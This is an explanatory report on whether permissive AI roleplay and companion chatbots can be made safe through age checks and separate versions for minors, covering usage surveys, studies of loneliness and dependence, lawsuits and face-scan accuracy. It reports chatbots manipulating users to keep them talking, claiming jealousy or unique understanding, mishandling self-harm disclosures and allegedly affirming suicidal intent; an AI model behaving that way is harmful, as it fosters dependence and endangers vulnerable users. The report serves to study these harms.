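# Can permissive AI roleplay products be made safe through age assurance and segmentation?

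## What are permissive roleplay chatbots, and what would it mean to gate them?

A permissive roleplay product is a chatbot service that plays characters or partners and allows sexual, violent or otherwise mature content that mainstream assistants refuse. The user writes one side of a scene, and a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to continue a text plausibly) writes the other. The scene may be a romance, a horror story, or a chat with a boyfriend who remembers what happened yesterday. Teenagers like these products too, so some companies that sell or plan them propose to check users' ages and give adults the full product and minors a tamer version or none.

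### The products

On a character platform, users write the characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a popular example, has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. A creator has to supply only a name and an opening greeting, but can add a description and a longer definition of how the character behaves. The platform feeds this text to its model, which plays the character. New characters are public by default, so anyone who finds one can chat with it. Characters can be original, taken from existing fiction, such as Dumbledore, or based on real people, such as Elon Musk.

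Kieserman and colleagues collected the descriptions of about 5.8 million of these characters and analysed 1,468 of the most popular, along with a random 1,000. Among the popular ones, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, 26% a power imbalance, 18% an obsessive attachment, and 22% involved violence or abuse. The mafia figures of the title account for 8%. In the random sample intimacy fell to 51% and violence to 12%, so the most popular characters are also the more intimate and more violent ones. The numbers describe what creators wrote, though, and not what the model went on to say. Character.AI also filters sexual content. Some users complained that the filter stopped even cuddling and kissing, while others posted explicit scenes that had got past it. Permissiveness is a matter of degree, and a service can be stricter on paper than in use. (Character.AI announced in late 2025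 that it would bar under-18s.)

Companion chatbots are designed to keep up a continuing personal relationship with the user. On Replika, a long-standing example, each user customises a single bot. Rules on sex vary between these apps too. Nomi allows some sexual chat but blocks some extreme material, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*.

General assistants, the chatbots people use for homework and email, can also be permissive. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews media for families, found in a risk assessment that xAI's Grok already includes companion characters that engage in uncensored erotic roleplay. OpenAI has proposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, but after repeated delays it still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

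People pursue romances with AI on several kinds of product. The interviewees in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) had done so on 14 platforms, of which six were companion apps, three were roleplay platforms and five were general-purpose models. A rule that covered only apps marketed as companions would have missed at least eight of the 14.

Sex is only part of what draws people to these chatbots. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities about AI companions, found that sexual roleplay was the main topic of under 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. This probably understates how much sex there is in the chats, because the study gave each post only one topic, some of the forums ban explicit material, and people may not want to discuss sex with strangers. Still, it suggests that for many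 users the attachment matters at least as much as the erotica, so an age gate designed only around erotica may be aimed at the wrong thing.

### How a session differs from a film

A film classifier watches a film once, and everybody who later buys a ticket sees the same film. In a roleplay session, the model writes each line in response to the user's last one, so two people who open the same character will get different scenes, and there is no finished work to classify.

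A regulator can look at what a service is able to produce. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, advises in its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) for pornography providers that a company whose AI tool is not meant for pornography should still check whether it can generate some, and that a ban in the terms of service is not a sufficient safeguard. UK law treats material that a tool generates for a single user as published by the provider, however briefly it stays on the screen. The Part 5 duties do not cover pornography that consists only of text, the form much roleplay takes.

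A roleplay chatbot also speaks directly to the user, so a possessive lover is possessive about the user, not about another character as in a thriller. Kieserman and colleagues quote a popular Character.AI description that includes the words "Will kill for you. Clingy." The model can use anything the user has told it about their day, their loneliness or their tastes.

Sessions also have no fixed end. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, cites reports of teenagers using it for as long as seven hours a day and describes emails from new characters meant to draw users further into the library. Common Sense Media found that Grok has relationship levels, "streaks" that unlock special clothing for the character, and push notifications that continue a sexual scenario after the user has put the phone down. It also found that companions built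 for teenagers became less safe with prolonged use, until they answered teen accounts in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit content. A tester who tried such a character for only ten minutes could easily have judged it safe.

Outsiders see very little of this. Other people can flag a post on TikTok or Instagram, but one-to-one chats are private and hard to monitor (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*).

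### Ways of establishing age

An age gate is the point at which a user must pass an age check before going further. What happens at the gate varies a good deal:

- Self-declaration: the user types a birth date or ticks a box. Grok's mobile app works this way at signup, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, and its website does not check at all.
- Age verification rests on a document or record. The user photographs a driving licence and then their own face, and software checks that the two match. A credit card or a bank's record of the customer's age can serve the same purpose.
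- Age estimation works from a trait that the user presents. Usually this is a face, which the user holds up to a phone camera, but it can be an email address: one with a history at a mortgage lender probably belongs to an adult.
- Age inference, or age prediction, works from behaviour on the service. An account whose owner asks for help with eighth-grade algebra every weekday afternoon probably belongs to a child.

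Age assurance is the umbrella term for verification, estimation and inference. Sources disagree on whether it also covers self-declaration. UK law excludes self-declaration, while the EDPB (2025), the board of the European Union's data protection authorities, lists it as a category of age assurance but has "serious doubts" that it works where the risks are high. Sources also classify some methods differently. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard on the subject, treats behaviour analysis as estimation and possession of a credit card as inference.

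Services can combine methods. A face scan cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so Ofcom wants services to set a challenge age, a threshold above the legal one, when they use age estimation. With a challenge age of 25, a user who looks 30 gets in without another check, while a user who looks 22 must pass a second one, such as photo ID.

Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) pointed out that age inference works only after a child has signed up and used the service long enough to leave a pattern. A company can therefore use it to move someone to a different version of a chatbot later, but not to prevent them from signing up.

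### Excluding minors or giving them another version

Segmentation means running separate versions of a product, with different rules, for different groups of users. A company that has sorted its users by age can shut minors out altogether or give them a restricted version, and regulators distinguish between the two. *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, reads EU guidance for online platforms as separating age assurance used to restrict access from age assurance used to make a service age-appropriate. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) describes a similar distinction in the UK code of practice for services where users share content. Under that code, a provider should keep children off the entire service if its main purpose is to host content harmful to them, but only away from the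 harmful content if the service merely fails to prohibit it.

Some chatbots already have restricted versions for minors. Five of the 14 platforms in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* had an "underage mode", in which a guardian sets a password to restrict adult content. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has had a separate version for users it identifies as 13 to 17. According to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), this version has tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content, and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user.

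That last rule addresses a problem that removing explicit content does not solve. When OpenAI announced its plans for erotica, the investor Mark Cuban objected, in posts that Roytburg quotes, "This is not about porn." He worried that children would form relationships with a chatbot without their parents' knowledge. A company that shuts minors out keeps them from both the relationships and the sexual content, at least on its own service. If it offers them a restricted version instead, it has to decide what to do about a chatbot that plays a devoted boyfriend, available at any hour, without any sexual content.

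An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor loses the service if minors are blocked, but gets a duller chatbot if minors are given a restricted version. The duller chatbot is annoying, but it leaves the company freer to err on the side of caution.

### The proposal

The best statement of the case for gating is *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that the company's principles of privacy, freedom and teen safety conflict, and that for teenagers safety comes first. For everyone else, the internal slogan was "Treat our adult users like adults". Under this approach, ChatGPT should flirt or help with a story that depicts a suicide if an adult asks, but not if a teenager does. To tell them apart, OpenAI planned to predict age from how people use ChatGPT, default to the under-18 version when in doubt, and ask for ID in some cases or countries.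 A month later Altman announced erotica for "verified adults", arguing that safety restrictions had made ChatGPT less enjoyable.

There is a good case for gating. With a single set of rules for everyone, a company must either refuse adults things that are legal for them to read and write, or leave children exposed to things almost nobody thinks they should have. Societies already restrict alcohol and cinema tickets by age, and few people think this wrongs either group. Adults also get something out of these products. Reddit users in the study by Kieserman and colleagues wrote of experiencing affection they had never had from a partner and of exploring sexual interests. One described rehearsing situations that had set off past mental health episodes, in a setting where nobody could get hurt. A blanket ban would take all of that away to protect children, when on this view a decent age check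 could protect them instead.

### What "safe" means, and what the proposal needs

Gating can count as safe for minors even if a child occasionally gets through. A reasonable standard is something like the one in UK law, which requires pornography services to ensure that children are "not normally able to encounter" the material. Any restricted version for minors should also avoid fostering dependence or responding badly to a child in crisis.

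A permissive roleplay product is safe for adults who choose violent or sexual stories if it does not deepen a crisis, foster a dependence they don't want, or expose what they told it. Getting the story they chose is not in itself a harm. The product is safe for third parties if other people's roleplay does not injure them. Third parties did not choose to be involved, and they include real people whom users turn into characters and anyone a user might treat worse because of what happened in the chat.

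To deliver all this, the proposal needs five things to be true.

1. The harms fall mainly on minors. A gate does nothing for an adult who passes through it. The EDPB holds that many online risks affect both groups but that those arising from a service's design or functioning are generally higher for children. The proposal needs somewhat more than that, namely that the harm left over once the children have gone is small, or that something else deals with it.

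2. The check tells minors from adults. It can go wrong in two directions. The false adult rate is the share of minors whom it classifies as adults, and the false minor rate is the share of adults whom it classifies as minors. A single accuracy figure can hide a bad result on either.

3. Excluded minors do not reach the same content another way. They might get past the gate itself, with a VPN (software that disguises a user's location) or an obliging older brother, which is circumvention. Or they might go to a different service that has no gate, which is displacement. A company can work on circumvention, but it has no control over what its competitors do.

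4. What remains inside the adult version is acceptable for adults and third parties. This is where harm reduction comes in: measures that permit an activity but lower its damage, such as spending limits or letting users lock themselves out. It is also where the content of the characters matters. Of the popular Character.AI descriptions that gave an age, 21% included a character between 13 and 17, and some of the relationships that Kieserman and colleagues coded as taboo paired a minor with an adult. The age of the user does not settle whether a company should offer that.

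5. The cost to lawful users is proportionate. Adults may have to hand over a face scan or a passport to talk to a chatbot, and some will lack the right document or refuse. Altman conceded that asking for ID is "a privacy compromise for adults" and thought it worth making. The EU guidelines have platforms ask whether less far-reaching measures would protect children equally well.

A company could miss one of these and still do some good. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) calls age verification a starting point and not a catch-all solution, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend. The claim that gating makes the products safe requires all five, and improving one can worsen another. If a service raises its challenge age from 21 to 25, fewer 16-year-olds will get through on a face scan, but more 23-year-olds will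 have to show ID, and some of them may switch to a service with no gate.

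## Who is harmed by these products, and does age predict it?

The case for age gating depends first on the claim that the harms fall mainly on minors. Testing that claim requires data on how many people of each age use these products and how they fare afterwards. Surveys measure use by age reasonably well, but it is much harder to establish how users of different ages fare afterwards, partly because nearly all the good studies recruited adults.

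### How many teenagers use them

The most quoted figure, from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. That survey covered 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 8% from an early 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, conducted for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

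Most of that gap probably comes from the wording. The American researchers told teenagers that ChatGPT or Claude counted if they used it as a companion, for example to chat about their day. The Australian researchers showed children a list of apps and counted as companions only those marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support. Even among the Australians aged 13 to 17, just 10% had used one. But about four in ten of all the children surveyed, and half of those who had used a general assistant, had used one for something personal, such as health advice or hanging out.

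Questions about specific uses produce figures in between. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 from autumn 2025, in which 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. An earlier Pew report found that 9% of teenagers had used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. So perhaps one teenager in ten has tried a dedicated companion app, and a larger group uses ordinary chatbots for some of the same things.

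Of the Australian children, 2% had used a companion app whose own terms restrict it to adults, such as Nomi or Chub AI. This is the closest thing to a figure for permissive products, and it may well be too low. Herbert and colleagues recruited the children through their parents, and only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion app knew about it.

Adults use chatbots this way too. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives American figures for February 2026:

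| Age | Emotional support or advice | Companionship |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% |

The United States has roughly two and a half times as many people aged 18 to 29 as aged 13 to 17. Combined with the 12% of teenagers who turn to chatbots for emotional support, this implies that about four young adults do so for every teenager. Teenage users would have to be harmed at about four times the rate of young adult users for the total harm in each group to be equal.

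### Sexual content

Age matters most for sexual content, since adults who choose erotica are not harmed by getting it. In the Australian survey, 7% of the teenagers who had used any assistant or companion had received a nude or sexual image from it or interacted with it sexually. Herbert and colleagues could not tell whether the teenagers had asked for this, and note that exploring sexuality is a normal part of growing up.

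Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among those who used chatbots, 17% reported that one had said or shown them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age", a broader category than sexual content. Only a third of that 17% had told a trusted adult about the most recent occasion.

Both surveys group companion apps with chatbots like ChatGPT, so the rates on permissive products could be much higher. eSafety questioned four companion services (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI) and concluded that they were failing to protect children from sexually explicit material. Nobody followed these children to see whether the exposure harmed them, so the evidence shows only that they were exposed, though most people would want to prevent that anyway.

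### Self-harm and the death cases

In the Australian survey, 4% of children who had used an assistant or companion said the AI had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. That wording covers crash diets as well as self-harm. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, describes more serious failures, in which companions taunted users who mentioned self-harm or carried on without properly addressing suicidal thoughts. Most of the four services eSafety questioned did not refer users who talked about suicide or self-harm to support services. These failures are dangerous for adults who are suicidal or self-harming as well as for teenagers.

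The best-known lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn her son into a sexualised and dependent relationship, and that the product lacked adequate safeguards when he wrote about suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, so no court decided whether the chats caused his death.

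Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died by suicide in Texas in July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that November, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from his family and, in an hours-long conversation on the night he died, affirmed his intention to kill himself. ChatGPT is not a permissive roleplay product, but the complaint describes it acting as an isolated young man's confidant, which is what companion chatbots are for. Because Shamblin was an adult, an age check set at 18 would not have kept him out.

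These cases show that a chatbot can be closely involved in a user's last months at either age, but not how often its involvement changes the outcome. Some people turn to chatbots because they are already in distress, and among many millions of users some would die by suicide even if the chatbots did nothing wrong. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to who is most at risk. The parents of a dead 14-year-old are likely to search his phone and find a lawyer, whereas nobody may ever read the chats of a middle-aged man who lived alone.

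### Emotional dependence

The evidence on dependence among teenagers is mostly testimony. The studies reviewed in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* describe failed attempts to stop, lost sleep and missed schoolwork, and one teenager who could not stay off the website for more than an hour. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of teen-relevant Reddit discussions, found similar accounts of attachment and of chatbots replacing people, as well as accounts of support and practice for real relationships. People who post about their problems are not a random sample of users, so these accounts establish that the problem exists but not how common it is.

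Some of the pull comes from what the chatbots write. Of the children in the Australian survey who had used an assistant or companion, 8% said one had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, 5% said one had suggested it was the only one who really understood them, and 3% said one had claimed to be jealous of their friends or family.

The experiments are all on adults. The best-known is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 981 people with an average age of 40 used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

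Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. This is the result people usually cite, but it is correlational. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the time spent, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked for longer. The randomised comparisons were less alarming. Participants told to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Loneliness fell a little across the whole sample, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as the time of year. The average participant used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, far less than the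 seven hours reported for some teenagers on Character.AI.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika every day for three weeks or to play word games as a control. It found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. This is mildly reassuring about the average user over three weeks, but a trial this small could miss a modest effect or a severe one confined to a few people.

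In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot actively seeks a relationship. They took an openly available language model and located a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking. Adding the pattern while the model ran made it warm, humorous and forthcoming about its supposed feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model cool and formal. They used this method to set relationship-seeking at five levels, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one level each. These participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate 1,506 people had only one conversation.

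On scales of 0 to 100, people given a relationship-seeking version of the AI were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people given a relationship-avoiding one. They were also about 6 points keener on having AI companionship in future. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants' emotional and social health was the same in both groups.

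Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot even as they liked it less, a pattern familiar from addiction research. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. The first estimate is statistically fairly weak (one-sided p = 0.025), and the pattern is far short of a diagnosis. But because participants were assigned at random, this is the best evidence that a chatbot's manner can itself cause attachment, in this case among ordinary adults who used it for a few minutes a day. The effect was strongest at a moderate setting, close to how typical 2025 models behave.

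Two studies followed people who had chosen to use chatbots. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, participants who used it intensively, used it for companionship or confided in it had lower wellbeing, after adjustment for their wellbeing at the first survey. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The effects were small, and the researchers measured time with people only at the second survey, so it is hard to know whether spending less time with others lowered participants' wellbeing or resulted from it. Heavy users were also less likely to complete the second survey, and the later wellbeing of those who dropped out is unknown.

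Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries, four times over a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. They interpret the results to mean that lonely people turn to chatbots, which may then make their loneliness worse.

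### Delusion

The evidence on delusion is thinner. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites an analysis that found "reality dissociation" in a Reddit community for people with AI boyfriends. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100, relative to a month with a relationship-avoiding one. A single conversation did not raise it. Believing that a chatbot is conscious is not a psychiatric symptom, and most participants still did not believe it. But it is a little unsettling that a month is enough to change adults' views about what they are talking to, and a permissive companion that insists it loves the user has much longer to influence those views.

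The most serious allegations again concern an adult. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her 56-year-old son's paranoid beliefs, including some about her, before he killed her and then himself. None of this evidence gives a rate of harm for either age group, so the two groups' rates can't be compared.

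### People outside the chat

If the allegations in the Adams case are true, the person harmed never used the product. Age checks on users do very little to protect people in her position.

Age checks do even less about sexual roleplay involving children. eSafety found that the four companion services were not doing enough to stop users from generating child sexual exploitation material, and that most did not warn users that creating it may be a crime. An adult who wants this material will pass an age check without lying, and a company that relaxes its rules because all its users are adults could easily make the problem worse.

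The same is true of sexual roleplay about real people. If a user turns his ex-girlfriend into a character, his being 30 doesn't make it any better for her. An age gate would still have some value, because it would stop some teenagers from doing this to classmates. How often people of any age do it is unknown. Friends and partners can also be harmed, because they see less of someone who is absorbed in a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues raise this harm but did not measure it.

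### Who benefits

Lonely people often report that companions help, and they seem to be right about short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of studies in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely, and that the association was stronger for those with fewer human ties. Among users, however, those who were more dependent were lonelier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests that companions may be a lifeline for some students in acute distress and deserve careful study rather than dismissal.

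Lonely people turn up in the evidence both as those who benefit most and as those most harmed. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the positive link between companion use and wellbeing was strongest among very lonely adults. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. The studies differ in country, product and measure, and surveys taken at one moment cannot separate a chatbot's effects on lonely people from their reasons for using it. A rule excluding all lonely adults would probably deprive many of them of something valuable.

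*What Parents Can See* (2026) notes that research on benefits has not looked at adolescents specifically, though teenagers and younger children do report some. In the Australian survey, 45% of children who had used an assistant or companion had at some point felt liked, valued or accepted by it. In Britain, Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) found that 12% of children who used chatbots did so because they had nobody else to talk to. The 12% figure could be read as evidence of a benefit or of isolation.

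### Age, vulnerability or heavy use?

Age is a good predictor of who uses chatbots for comfort. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) compared 361 people in two age groups, 18 to 24 and 48 to 54. The younger group used chatbots more, took more comfort from them and were lonelier. Loneliness was associated with finding chatbots easier than people in the younger group but not the older one, though the difference between the groups in this association was statistically marginal.

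Age is a much worse predictor of who comes to harm. Among the Australian children, potentially harmful interactions were about as common at 10 as at 17. In the trial of adults by Fang and colleagues, older participants ended up slightly more dependent, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, older users of Character.AI were using it slightly more for companionship a year later. These are side findings and only weak evidence, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if susceptibility fell steadily with age.

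Intensity of use has the most consistent link with bad outcomes. Heavier use was associated with loneliness and dependence in the trial by Fang and colleagues, and with lower wellbeing among Character.AI users. Among children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of those who used any kind of AI daily, including homework tools, felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. But heavy use may be a symptom, because someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot will use it more, whatever started the dependence. This matters less to a company deciding which users to check on, since it can see that a user has been online for six hours without knowing why.

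Prior vulnerability is the most plausible reason some users fare so much worse than others, but researchers have not confirmed it. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, by far the best predictor of loneliness at the end was loneliness at the start, which shows that lonely people tend to stay lonely, not that the chatbot hurt them more. Vulnerable children are certainly more exposed. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion app, against 7% of children without a disability. Among gay, bisexual and other sexually diverse teenagers it was 27%, against 8% of straight ones. Sexually diverse teenagers who used AI tools were also about twice as likely as straight users to report a harmful interaction, although the sample included fewer than 100 sexually diverse users. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, treats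 dependence as documented for some subgroups but not yet quantified as a causal effect across the population.

No study reviewed here measured minors and adults in the same way on the same product, and an ethics board might hesitate to approve a trial that gave 14-year-olds a relationship-seeking chatbot. So nobody knows whether a 15-year-old becomes attached faster than a 35-year-old or recovers more slowly. It would be reasonable to assume so and keep teenagers out, but excluding them on that assumption wouldn't mean that little harm remains. Removing minors may prevent most of the harm from sexual content. The best causal evidence on dependence, however, comes from adults, so a company that removed every minor would still need another way to protect its remaining users and the people they write about.

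## How accurately can a service tell a minor from an adult?

A passport would prove a user's exact age, but few people want to show one to a chatbot, so roleplay services rely on software that estimates age. Face scans made up 68% of completed age checks on the UK pornography services that Ofcom examined for its July 2026 report. These scans are reliable for a 40-year-old but much less so for a 17-year-old, and how many 17-year-olds get through depends heavily on how the service sets up the check.

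### How each method reaches a decision

In photo-ID matching, software reads the date of birth on the document, works out the user's age, and scores how closely the photo matches a live image of the user's face. The user passes if they are old enough and the score is above a cut-off. A careful provider also looks for signs of forgery and runs liveness detection, which tests whether the camera is pointing at a live person or a picture. Because the software calculates age from an exact birth date, a user one day short of 18 fails as surely as a 12-year-old. Mistakes happen when the software accepts a fake document or matches a face to somebody else's ID. Most services that listed this method gave Ofcom little detail on how they assess whether a document is genuine.

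Other checks rely on records held by other organisations. A bank check uses the age in the bank's files, and a digital identity service verifies a person once and then confirms their age elsewhere (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK social media ban*). In the UK, a credit card is evidence that someone is an adult because only adults can hold one, but the service must check that the card is not a debit card.

Facial age estimation software predicts a person's age from a photograph or video frame (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*). It does not identify the user. Developers train it on faces of known age. For a new face, it estimates an age, such as 19.4, which the service compares with its threshold.

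For an email check, the provider looks up the address's history with organisations such as banks and utility companies. A phone-network check looks up whether adult content is blocked on the user's number. UK mobile operators block this content by default until the account holder proves they are 18, so an unblocked number suggests an adult. Both methods assess the account, not the person using it. A failed check is also weak evidence that the user is a minor, because a 30-year-old's new email address looks much like a child's.

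Age inference takes longer. On the four social media services that Ofcom found using it, users declare an age when they join, and a statistical model then predicts from their activity and account details whether they are adults. Some services rerun the model as more activity accumulates. If the prediction is uncertain, or if a user's behaviour doesn't fit their stated age, the service may ask for a face scan or an ID.

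ChatGPT's system is similar. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it predicts age from signals linked to the account, and an updated prediction can move a user from the adult version to the teen version. An adult placed there by mistake can verify their age to leave it.

### Measuring the errors

The false adult rate is the share of minors checked who are classified as adults, and the false minor rate is the share of adults checked who are classified as minors, so neither depends on how many minors or adults use the service. Engineers usually call the false adult rate a "false positive rate" because being classified as an adult is the positive result.

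An overall accuracy figure can hide a service's error rates for minors and adults. Suppose a service checks 200 minors and 800 adults, passes 20 of the minors, and stops 80 of the adults. Both error rates are 10%, and the check is right 90% of the time. If the service instead let everybody in, it would still be right 80% of the time, but its false adult rate, the share of minors it passes as adults, would be 100%.

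Developers of software that estimates age in years tend to quote its mean absolute error, which is the average gap between people's estimated and true ages, regardless of whether each estimate was too high or too low. If the software estimates that three 17-year-olds are 15, 18 and 20, the gaps are 2, 1 and 3 years, and the mean absolute error is 2 years.

Mean absolute error measures how far off the estimates are, but not whether they are too high or too low. Software that estimates every 17-year-old to be 19 has a mean absolute error of 2 years, and so does software that estimates every 17-year-old to be 15. With a threshold of 18, the first admits all of them and the second admits none.

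### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical product's software is right on average at every age, and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 years. About two-thirds of its estimates would fall within 3 years of the true age, and its mean absolute error would be about 2.4 years.

A user of age *a* passes a threshold *T* if the software's error is at least *T* − *a*. For a 17-year-old to pass a threshold of 18, the software has to overestimate their age by at least one year, or a third of a standard deviation, which happens about 37% of the time. If the service sets a challenge age of 25, the overestimate has to be at least eight years, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

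| True age | Passes at 18 | Passes at 21 | Passes at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 15 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 19 | 63% | 25% | 2% |
| 22 | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 95% |

The improvement requires more adults to take a second check, such as photo ID. At a challenge age of 25, the face scan sends about 98% of 19-year-olds and 5% of 30-year-olds to this check. Almost all 18- and 19-year-olds therefore have to prove their age another way, which affects many potential users because companion chatbots are popular with young adults.

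The challenge age only helps if the follow-up check is accurate. If the follow-up reruns the same software with the threshold back at 18, the false adult rate for 17-year-olds returns to 37%. If it is an ID check that wrongly passes 1% of minors, the overall rate is about 1.4%, and most of those errors come from the ID check.

### Trying again

A 17-year-old who fails can try again. If each attempt were independent, with the same 37% chance of passing, three attempts at a threshold of 18 would let in 75% of 17-year-olds, and five would let in 90%. At a challenge age of 25, three attempts would raise the pass rate from 0.4% to only 1.1%.

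But attempts are not independent, because much of the error comes from the face itself. A 17-year-old with a full beard looks old for his age each time he tries. Four services told Ofcom that their face software always produces the same output for the same input, so resubmitting an identical photo does not change the result. Lighting, angle and expression can still vary between attempts.

Suppose the 3-year standard deviation combines a stable part of 2.83 years, which belongs to the face, and a part of 1 year that changes from photo to photo. (The squares add up, since 8 + 1 = 9.) Three attempts would then get about 48% of 17-year-olds past a threshold of 18, and five would get about 52%. Retries still help, but much less than the simple calculation suggests. The stable part also means that a teenager whose age the software estimates as 26 will probably pass on every service that uses the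 same software, and an adult with a young face will keep failing.

Services can limit retries. Among those Ofcom questioned, three described capping the number of attempts, one described imposing a waiting period, and 11 described removing a method after repeated failures. Switching methods is harder to deal with, because the services offered an average of three and errors in face scans are largely unrelated to errors in email lookups. If each of three methods had a false adult rate of 5% and their errors were independent, 14% of minors could pass at least one. Ofcom sensibly encourages services to offer several methods so that adults who can't use one have another, but each added method also gives minors another chance. All of this assumes that minors present their own faces and accounts.

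### Laboratory tests of face scans

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing public test of software that estimates age from faces. Developers submit their software voluntarily, and NIST tests it on its own machines. According to Regula, an identity-software vendor, NIST measures how close the estimates are to people's true ages and, for a given legal age limit, how many minors would pass and how many adults the software would wrongly challenge. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) initially covered six algorithms, which varied widely in performance. Hanaoka told NIST's press office that there was "room for improvement across the board".

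Results have improved since. In NIST's May 2025 update, an algorithm from the German company Dermalog had the lowest false adult rate at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7% (plus or minus one percentage point), according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. At that rate, about one minor in 60 would pass without a second check.

That result is good, but worse than the worked example. Under the bell curve above, someone one day short of their 18th birthday would pass a challenge age of 25 only 1% of the time, and younger children would almost never pass. Real software must either have a wider spread of errors than the example assumes or make more large errors than a bell curve predicts.

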